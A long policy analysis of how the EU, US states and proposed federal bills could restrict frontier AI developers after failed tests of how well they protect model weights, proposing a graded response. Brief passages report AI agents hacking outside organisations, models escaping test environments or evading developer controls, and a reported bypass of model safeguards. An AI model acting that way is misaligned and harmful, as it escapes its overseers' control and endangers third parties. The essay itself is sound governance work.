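The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the security duty, so the Commission would probably have to evaluate the model and show a concern that matters across the Union before it could require a repair. It can fine developers for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act more generally, including breaches of Article 55.

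These powers may not cover the weights of unreleased models, which a thief would most want. The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, which the European Commission explains as first making it available there. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the security and reporting duties may therefore not apply during internal testing. The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading, in which a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. That reading makes more sense for security, since stealing the weights is as harmful shortly before release as after it.

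The Commission may soon have to defend the broader reading of the Act. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, which raised the question whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

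The Commission may also learn about failures from insiders. It has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report suspected breaches, as Gao explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). An employee could use it to report that a company had failed a private security test and had not fixed the weakness it revealed.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its framework, makes false statements about it or fails to report a serious incident.

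The law penalises a developer for weak security only if the developer has broken a promise. A developer that promises only to limit the number of employees who can reach its weights, and does so, could fail every weight-protection test without violating its framework. If it promised to stop criminal gangs and then failed to stop testers with similar skills, the state would have a better case, but would still have to show that the failure amounted to a breach. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the promises vague.

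SB 53 also has an odd gap in its reporting rule, which counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer searched its records after a failed test and discovered that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model six months earlier, it might not have to tell the state.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, broadly follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows larger fines for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as its main distinguishing feature. An auditor might suggest a mock attack, but none of the three laws authorizes state officials to run one.

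### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with four colleagues. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in committee early that month. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

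The bill would require a large developer to publish and comply with a framework that covers the security of its weights. Unlike California, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write them. The requirements could specify an attacker that every developer must be able to stop, but the bill does not require them to include one.

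Developers would face one or two outside checks, depending on their size. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would need an annual audit of whether they followed their own framework. Those that had spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. The second check is much more useful for security, because a developer could pass the audit by following a bad plan. The NRC's own review panel described that problem at nuclear plants in 1998.

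Neither check has to include a mock attack. A verification organisation could probably stage one, since the developer would have to give it access to systems and staff, and it could bring in specialists. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether the developer had made recommended corrections. This is close to a power to order a retest, but an organisation hired by the developer would do the assessment.

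The timetable after a bad assessment is slow by nuclear standards. The developer has 14 days to describe the actions it has taken or plans to take. The verification organisation then has seven days to give its opinion, and the developer must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment. The bill doesn't require temporary protections in the meantime, and an attacker who found the same path as the testers could copy the weights well before the first deadline.

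The bill is also unclear about whether a developer can be penalized if it responds on time but does not make the recommended corrections. The verification section sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failures such as refusing access or missing a report, but it does not list refusing to make corrections. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory, and a developer that refuses might also be violating its own framework. But Congress could remove the doubt by adding one clause.

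The reporting rule is clearer than California's. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Access gained by testers during a weight-protection test would probably not count, because they had authorisation, but evidence of an earlier intruder would.

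### Emergency orders for an imminent risk

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or use inside the company if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping to create certain weapons, acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

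An order could depend on whether the developer had particular security measures in place. For instance, the Secretary could forbid the use of a model until the developer had closed the testers' path and replaced the exposed passwords. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would usually give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

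Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day, or $450 million over the 45 days of a provisional order. Wilful violations could also bring up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

To issue an order after a failed weight-protection test, the Secretary would have to explain in writing why the weakness made a catastrophe imminent. That explanation would be plausible if testers with the skills of a criminal gang had taken, in two days, the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. It would be much harder to justify if only a national intelligence agency could have taken the weights, or if the model was no more dangerous than those anyone can download.

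The bill's wording also leaves a gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers harm from a model's "storage", but the emergency power applies only when the model's development, deployment or internal use presents the risk. A developer could argue that the power does not apply because the risk comes from storing the weights on a badly protected server, whether or not anyone is using them. The Secretary could reply that using a model requires keeping the weights on connected machines. Adding storage to the emergency power would settle the argument and let the Secretary order the developer to move the weights offline.

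The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill targets.

### Anthropic's draft

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises that coverage. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within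 72 hours of completing an assessment.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in who decides. Under the Act, the Secretary could issue an order, which the developer could then challenge. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before a model could be blocked. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

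This would be a poor fit for a failed weight-protection test. The test would show that someone could steal the model, but the government would still have to prove what a thief would do with it and how soon. A court hearing also takes time, and the path to the weights might stay open throughout. If the developer closed it the day before the hearing, the risk would arguably no longer be imminent, even though the search for an earlier theft might have barely begun.

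The case for involving a court is reasonable, because an official who can halt a company's main product on short notice might do so for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects the company's experience of being targeted by the executive branch. The FRONTIER Act addresses this concern by requiring an expedited hearing after the order, where the Secretary must justify it. That seems better suited to a security emergency, because a developer can resume a wrongly suspended service but can't recall stolen weights.

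Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors under the draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A weight-protection test is the kind of work an undemanding auditor would leave out, because it is expensive and embarrassing to the client.

Hashim, who is otherwise very critical of Anthropic's draft bill, says it has good provisions on company security protocols and on models that break out of containment. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

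### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and a proposed federal audit

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the government the most direct role in testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose inspectors staged the mock attack at Livermore. Developers of advanced models would have to take part before deploying them, and hand over code, training data or model weights on request.

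The bill would have the department use adversarial testers on the model, for example to see whether they can get around its safeguards. It does not provide for test attacks on the developer's network. It could even make security harder, because any weights the department received would be another copy to protect.

A House draft from June 2026 would have asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to audit the measures protecting model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. GAO's reports on Livermore and Y-12 show how useful such an audit can be, but GAO cannot fine or restrict anyone. The FRONTIER Act asks GAO only to study the market for verification organisations.

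### Government testers and contracts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute already test leading models by agreement with their developers. Their published work mostly concerns what a model can do and whether users can defeat its safeguards. Neither body has the legal power to demand a test or punish a developer for a bad result. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 added federal reviews of new frontier models, but these are also voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

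Both bodies could presumably extend their agreements to cover the protection of model weights if a developer consented. This may be the quickest way to start, since it needs no new law. But the developer could refuse, limit the testers to its best-defended systems, or end the arrangement after an embarrassing result.

The government has more leverage as a customer. A contract can set any security terms both sides accept, such as access for government testers, a deadline for repairs and the right to stop paying. Cloud services sold to federal agencies usually need approval under a programme called FedRAMP, which has traditionally required yearly penetration tests. The government can withdraw that approval. However, those tests cover the service that the agencies use, and a developer might run that service in a separate, well-guarded environment while keeping the same weights on a less secure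 research system.

Losing a contract also hurts some developers more than others. A company that gets 2% of its revenue from federal work could decide that giving up that work is cheaper than rebuilding its data centres. The damage to its reputation with banks and other cautious customers might matter more than the lost payments.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that calls for stronger security as models' capabilities become more dangerous. None of these frameworks commits the company to a particular response if it fails a government test, but earlier versions included some firm promises about what would happen if security fell short.

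Of the AI developers' own security commitments, Anthropic's were the firmest. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025, models that crossed certain capability thresholds needed stronger security. If Anthropic could meet neither the required standard nor an equivalent temporary one, it would delete the model's weights and pause the training of comparable or more capable models until the required security was in place.

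Anthropic has since weakened these commitments. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied the higher standard, it narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to stop. In February 2026, it replaced the automatic pause with public goals and regular risk reports. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development. It also pointed out that no company could yet reach RAND's highest security level without government help. The second point is a good reason not to promise perfect security, but it does not explain why a company should carry on as normal after failing to meet a standard it could reach.

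OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires specified security controls for models with "High" capability. If a model reaches the next level, "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards and security controls. This commitment is strong, but the threshold is high enough that OpenAI could lose the weights of a very capable model, still rated only High, without having to halt. The 2025 revision also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly discloses that it is doing so.

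Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, said the company would hold back deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model approached a dangerous threshold before the protections were ready. The 2025 versions are more specific about security, recommending a level for each threshold based on RAND's scale. They are less firm about adopting the recommended measures, saying that whether the company does so may depend on whether other developers do too.

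All three companies can rewrite their frameworks, and competition gives them a reason to do so when their commitments become burdensome. SB 53 limits this slightly by requiring a large developer to follow its published framework and explain any material change within 30 days. But the developer can still lower its security standard and then comply with the lower one. The minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act would make that harder, which may be the bill's most useful contribution to the security of model weights.

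## Restricting deployment and training after a failed test

A government with the power to restrict a developer after a failed weight-protection test would still have to choose the right restriction. Most bills in Congress focus on blocking a model's release, which does little to prevent theft if the weights stay on the same machines. Moving the weights offline protects them much better. Halting training stops the developer from making a more valuable model behind defences that have just failed, but it doesn't protect existing models.

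### What each restriction does about theft

Suppose testers have copied a file standing in for model weights out of a developer's network through a supplier's software. The developer closed that path within hours, but the same software runs in many other parts of its network and will take three months to replace. Until then, an intruder might find a similar path to the real weights.

If public use were suspended, an intruder with a stolen administrator's password could still copy the model's weights. But the suspension would let the developer slow such copying by cutting the outgoing data limit on its servers from hundreds of megabits per second to about one, since the model would no longer be sending answers to customers. An order that suspended public use without requiring the tighter limit would cut off customers but do little to protect the weights.

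Tampering is a better reason to suspend public use. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that security standards should cover unauthorised modification as well as theft. An intruder who could alter the weights might make the model secretly serve someone else's interests, and every customer would then be using the altered model. The developer can check for tampering by computing a fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if the contents do, and comparing it with one it recorded when training ended. That should take hours or days, so the suspension can be short.

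Once the weights are offline, a remote intruder cannot copy them, although a dishonest employee could still steal a drive that holds them. Even the developer's own researchers cannot use the model until the weights are back online.

Other restrictions fall between these. The developer can limit internal use to the few people and AI agents that need it, which leaves an intruder fewer accounts to take over. The government can bar the developer from copying the weights to new sites. If each of four sites adds half a percentage point to the monthly chance of theft, two more sites would raise it from 2% to 3%. A ban would prevent that increase but would not reduce the 2% risk from the existing sites.

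| Restriction | Theft of existing weights | Theft of future weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend public use | Little effect without a tighter limit on outgoing data | No effect | Customers lose the service |
| Limit internal use | Moderate reduction | Moderate reduction, if the limit covers new models | Slower research |
| Bar new sites | Stops the risk from growing | Stops the risk from growing | Less capacity |
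| Move weights offline | Large reduction | No effect | Nobody can use the model |
| Cap the capability of new models | No effect | Limits what a thief could gain | The best models arrive later |
| Halt training | No effect | No new weights to steal while it lasts | All new models arrive later |

### Theft risk over a three-month repair

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the developer still faces a 2% chance of theft each month after closing the path the testers used. The chance of no theft in three months is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, so the chance of theft over that period is 5.9%.

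| Protection during the repair | Chance of theft per month | Chance over three months |
|---|---|---|
| Only the testers' path closed | 2% | 5.9% |
| Interim measures: fewer copies, fewer people, a limit on outgoing data | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Weights offline | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Interim measures reduce the risk of theft by about two-thirds as much as offline storage would, and customers can keep using the model. If three months without the model cost the developer and its customers $1 billion, moving from interim measures to offline storage would be worthwhile only if a theft did more than about $56 billion of damage. Few commercial losses are that large, but the damage from an attack with a biological weapon could be.

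The answer changes if the weights are easier to steal. Suppose ordinary criminals could find a path to them, and the monthly chance of theft was 8% even with interim measures. The three-month risk would be 22%, and offline storage would pay for itself if a theft did more than about $4.6 billion of damage. A government therefore needs to know both how dangerous the model is and how skilled a thief would have to be.

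Delay also increases the risk. If the developer spends the first half-month arguing about the order, with only the testers' path closed, and then takes the weights offline, the total risk is 1.5% instead of 0.6%. Interim measures during that half-month would reduce the total risk to 0.9%, so the developer should start them at once, whatever the government decides later.

### Halting training or capping new models

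Now suppose the developer is also training a model worth four times as much to a thief, and that training will finish a month into the repair. With interim measures, the new model would be exposed for two months at 0.8% a month, a 1.6% chance of theft. The old model's chance is higher, at 2.4%, but the new model would account for nearly three-quarters of the expected loss because it is worth more. Halting training would remove the new model's share of that loss and leave the old model's unchanged.

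A halt to training has to include securing the partly trained model. Developers regularly save copies of the weights so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work, and a copy saved near the end of training may be almost as useful as the finished model. Those copies need the same protection as any other weights. Pausing briefly to move them somewhere safer makes more sense than stopping abruptly and leaving them on the training machines.

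The developer might not need to stop training if it could protect the new weights during the run. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes standards for controlling access to training systems in ways that have a negligible effect on their speed. Developers would be much more willing to use such controls than ones that slowed every run.

A cap on new models is milder than a halt. The developer could keep training smaller models, but none more dangerous than those it had shown it could protect. Such a cap is hard to check in advance because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A limit on the computing power used for training is easier to check, although better techniques let a developer train a more capable model with the same computing power.

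A new bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They describe it as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development and with AI systems that improve their successors. The power to set these limits isn't tied to weight security, but officials could presumably use it after a failed test.

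### The export-licence order of June 2026

US export controls have already caused a leading developer to withdraw its models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, even to its foreign employees in the United States. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) calls this the first direct use of US export controls on model weights.

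The department acted because a reported way around the models' safeguards could have let users find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies that used Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter.

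The order dealt with misuse by customers, and Mills gives no indication that it made the weights harder to steal. The case does show that a narrow restriction can become a global shutdown if the developer cannot apply it narrowly. Developers could prepare by working out which customers they would keep serving, and how.

The episode is also evidence that the government can restore a service in stages and lift a restriction quickly, but Anthropic had to negotiate to get the restriction lifted. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April amount to a licensing regime, although the administration's June executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing. Under an informal system, the government can act quickly, but developers may not know what they have to do to comply.

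### Proposals that link release to security

Several published proposals would let officials block a model, but few would allow it on the grounds that the model's weights were badly protected. The now-defunct *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) came close. It would have had federal cybersecurity officials set standards for safeguarding model weights and required developers to implement them. Before a release, a new office in the Commerce Department could have taken up to 90 days to review the model and the developer's compliance.

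The bill linked security to release only weakly. The office could prohibit deployment only if the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Officials might have argued that poorly protected weights were such a risk, but the bill did not state this. It also defined deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so a developer could have kept using a model internally after its deployment was prohibited, with the weights still exposed. The bill did allow fines of up to $1 million a day for ignoring the security standards.

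*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) focuses more directly on theft. It would sort models by hazard level, as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities, and require safeguards for each level. Federal examiners inside the companies would test whether the safeguards protected each model from theft and misuse. The proposal includes liability and penalties for companies that knowingly conceal or recklessly ignore risks, but it doesn't specify what would happen to a model whose safeguards failed the test.

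Three newer bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compared them on 4 December:

- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside developers to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet standards set by the government.
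- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before each release and leave the testing to independent organisations.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations and would set no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would fit a failed weight-protection test best, because it covers internal use and the government would do the testing itself. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's emergency power as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and a model on a badly protected server may not clearly meet that description. Most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months, so they would not apply until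 mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

Other proposals concern what a model can do. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the National Security Agency to check whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons before they are released. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Shutting down a model leaves its weights in place, so such an order would also need to cover how the weights are stored.

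Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block the release of unsafe AI models. Developers could challenge a block in federal court. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

Developers' own pledges are often too vague to serve as a pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", but gives it no credit for a measurable threshold. The company also promised to strengthen its defences only once it saw evidence of dangerous capabilities, by which time the weights worth stealing would already exist.

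### Military networks and European banks

The US military can disconnect a poorly defended network from the rest of its networks. A site needs approval to connect to the Defense Information Systems Network, according to the *Connection Approval Office Overview* from DISA, the agency that runs much of the military's communications. Inspectors then assess the sites. The current inspections use measures of risk "supporting disconnect decisions", according to a briefing published by AFCEA, a military communications association.

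That wording suggests that a bad result informs the decision to disconnect a site but does not trigger it automatically. This is sensible, because disconnecting a base may endanger the operations that depend on it. The military also learned not to rely on checklists. When it introduced a more threat-focused inspection, its director of inspections told DISA that commanders would see that a compliant site is not necessarily secure. The same caution applies to AI developers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that RAND's security levels draw partly on existing government standards, and a developer could meet every item in those standards and still lose its weights to a good team of testers.

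Disconnecting a site from outside networks is a good example of how to handle model weights after a failed test. It cuts the connection that an attacker would use, and the site can often keep working locally. A developer can do something similar by moving its weights to an isolated network, although customers outside that network would lose access to the model.

European banks provide a precedent for testing without a shutdown. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, the most important banks, including those of global systemic importance (ECB, 2025), must undergo "threat-led" tests, in which testers imitate real attackers. The tests run on live systems, normally at least every three years, according to *TLPT Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, a guide from the security company Yogosha. Afterwards the bank sends the authorities its main findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

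The bank then receives an attestation. *Threat-led penetration testing (TLPT)*, from the Dutch central bank (DNB), describes it as proof that the test met the required quality. A bank can therefore do badly at keeping the attackers out, write an honest repair plan and still receive the attestation. This gives banks much less reason to argue for an easy test. The NRC hoped for the same effect when it dropped its labels.

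*DORA*, from the Austrian regulator FMA, says reports on resilience tests of any kind should give the severity of each weakness, the action taken and proof that the bank has overcome it. It also says banks should test again after major changes or incidents rather than wait for the next scheduled test.

None of these descriptions includes a requirement that a bank stop taking payments because testers got in. Closing a large bank could cause the harm that regulators want to prevent. A bank can also reverse some fraudulent transfers, whereas an AI developer cannot reverse the theft of its weights. This difference justifies stronger temporary restrictions for AI developers than for banks, but the banks' repair plans and proof of correction would also work well for developers.

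### A graded response

A government could combine these precedents by grading each failed test on how skilled an attacker the testers imitated, how far they got and how dangerous the model is. The grades below apply to a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a major cyberattack, and each is named after the main action it requires.

| How far the testers got | Imitating an amateur | Imitating a criminal gang or insider | Imitating a leading intelligence service |
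|---|---|---|---|
| Office systems, with no path to the weights | Contain | Repair | Repair |
| A machine that can read the weights | Isolate | Contain | Repair |
| The stand-in file copied out | Isolate | Isolate | Contain |

The result would drop by one grade for a capable model without those dangerous abilities. It would always be Repair for a model no more capable than those anyone can download, since a thief would gain little.

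Contain lets a model stay in use even after testers imitating an intelligence service have copied the stand-in. No developer can yet reliably stop such a service, so applying the strictest grade could keep every leading model offline for years. Contain still makes theft harder while the developer and the government work on better defences.

| Grade | Existing model | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Use continues while the developer corrects the weakness | Training and release continue |
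| Contain | Public use continues behind a limit on outgoing data; only named staff have direct access; no new sites | Training continues, but the developer releases no more capable model until it passes a retest |
| Isolate | Weights go offline within two days, except for any copy that serves essential users from a tested site | Training of more capable models pauses until the new weights have a tested place to go |

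Contain holds back new releases because serving a popular model means copying its weights to many more machines. Holding back releases also gives the developer a good reason to finish the repair.

Under this grid, Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems would rate Repair if its AI agents were about as capable as a criminal gang. If amateurs could soon do the same with cheap agents, the entry would rate Contain. The government would have to revise its descriptions of attackers often, perhaps every six months.

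On the day of the failure, without waiting for a grade, the developer would take the emergency steps, such as preserving evidence and informing the government, and start interim measures. Officials would then have three days to issue the grade. The developer would have 14 days from the test to submit a repair plan with a date for each correction.

A developer could appeal to a panel independent of the testers and the officials who issued the grade. The panel would decide within seven days, and the restrictions would stay in force until then. A model isolated by mistake would therefore be out of service for about a week. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing deployment.

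The government would run two tests before lifting the restrictions. Testers would first retry the path that worked in the failed test, along with close variants of it. They would then have a fixed number of days to look for any other way in. Any new path would get its own grade, so a small problem found in the retest would not keep a large restriction in place.

The developer would report the details through a protected channel to a small group of officials. Each year the government would publish how many tests it had run, which attackers the testers imitated, how far they got and how long the repairs took, without naming companies or describing the paths the testers used. A shutdown cannot stay secret, because customers would notice within minutes. Thieves would also learn from the news where to look, so the developer should close the path and start the interim measures before it announces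 anything.

### Lost services and foreign competition

Taking a widely used model offline would hurt people who had nothing to do with the failure. A hospital might rely on it to sort test results, or a software company might have built its product around it. The developer can reduce the harm by offering an older, less dangerous model, which would usually be restricted less under the grid, but that won't help customers who need the newest one.

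An exemption for essential users could be safer than it sounds. Suppose 100 organisations together receive 20,000 words a second, at six bytes each. Their answers would fit within an outgoing limit of one megabit per second. At that limit, a thief who disguised the weights as answers would need about half a year to steal a two-terabyte file, twice as long as the repair would take. Each organisation would average 200 words a second, enough for several people at once but not for large teams of AI agents. The site serving these users would still need its own test, and its copy of the weights would add some risk to the 0.6% for offline storage.

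A pause in training also gives foreign developers time to catch up. Suppose a country's leading developer is nine months ahead of its foreign rivals, and a three-month halt cuts the chance of theft from 2.4% to 0.6%. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the halt saves about five days of the lead on average but gives up three months. On those figures, preserving a national lead can't justify the halt. The justification would have to be the harm a stolen model could do, or a much higher chance of theft.

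This is a good reason to keep training pauses short and rare. Under the design above, only Isolate requires a pause. The pause ends when the developer has a tested place for the new weights, which may be long before it has repaired the rest of its network. A pause would also set the country back less than the company if another domestic developer was close behind and could continue training.

### Who writes and runs the tests

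Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules come to serve the industry. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, and to require independent audits. Capture can still happen when the government sets the rules. The NRC wrote its own rules and later adopted much of what the nuclear industry had requested.

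Auditors that developers choose and pay are especially vulnerable. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether verification organisations remained independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes this requirement as a lesson from finance.

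A stronger safeguard would be for the government to choose the testers, rotate them between developers and pay them from a fee on the whole industry. Large developers might also welcome expensive rules that keep out smaller rivals. Basing restrictions on a model's capability helps protect those rivals, since a small company whose models are no better than downloadable ones would only have to fix the weaknesses the test found.

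Harsh consequences would also increase the pressure for easier tests, just as heavy fines for losing an exercise would at nuclear plants. Officials might feel that pressure too, because a failed test could force them to shut down a service that millions of people use. The government should therefore fix the attacker's budget, starting access and time before each test, and have the testers report to a different office from the one that issues the grade. It could also lower the severity grade by one level when a developer finds and reports an attack path itself, provided the developer has already taken the first steps and its records contain no sign of theft.

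The tests would also have to be good enough to support such decisions. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that third-party audits and requirements for government purchases would depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. *AI Security Priorities* notes that the security levels still need concrete definitions. Testers can easily check whether the stand-in file left the network, but judging which real attackers could have done the same is harder. Until testers agree on that, officials should reserve Isolate for cases in which testers with modest resources got the stand-in out.

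### Restrictions that outlast the fault

A restriction can easily stay in place after the developer has fixed the problem. Officials would take the blame if they lifted it and someone stole the weights a week later, while customers would bear most of the burden of another month's delay. The July bill, as summarized by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, sensibly addresses this by requiring each emergency order to state the conditions for ending it and requiring the Secretary of Commerce to withdraw the order once the developer meets them.

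Expiry dates also help, but if an order expires automatically, weights could go back online while still exposed. A better rule would end each restriction after 45 days unless officials showed that the weakness remained or that the developer had not yet asked for a retest. For the three-month repair, officials would have to renew the order once, which they could easily justify by showing that the supplier's software was still running in the network.

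A shortage of government testers could delay retests, so the government should have to begin each one within seven days of the developer's request. If it missed that deadline, the restriction would drop by one grade, from Isolate to Contain or from Contain to Repair, unless the appeal panel found this too dangerous. The developer would also have a reason to finish the repair quickly, because it would probably fail again if it requested a retest before the repair was ready.
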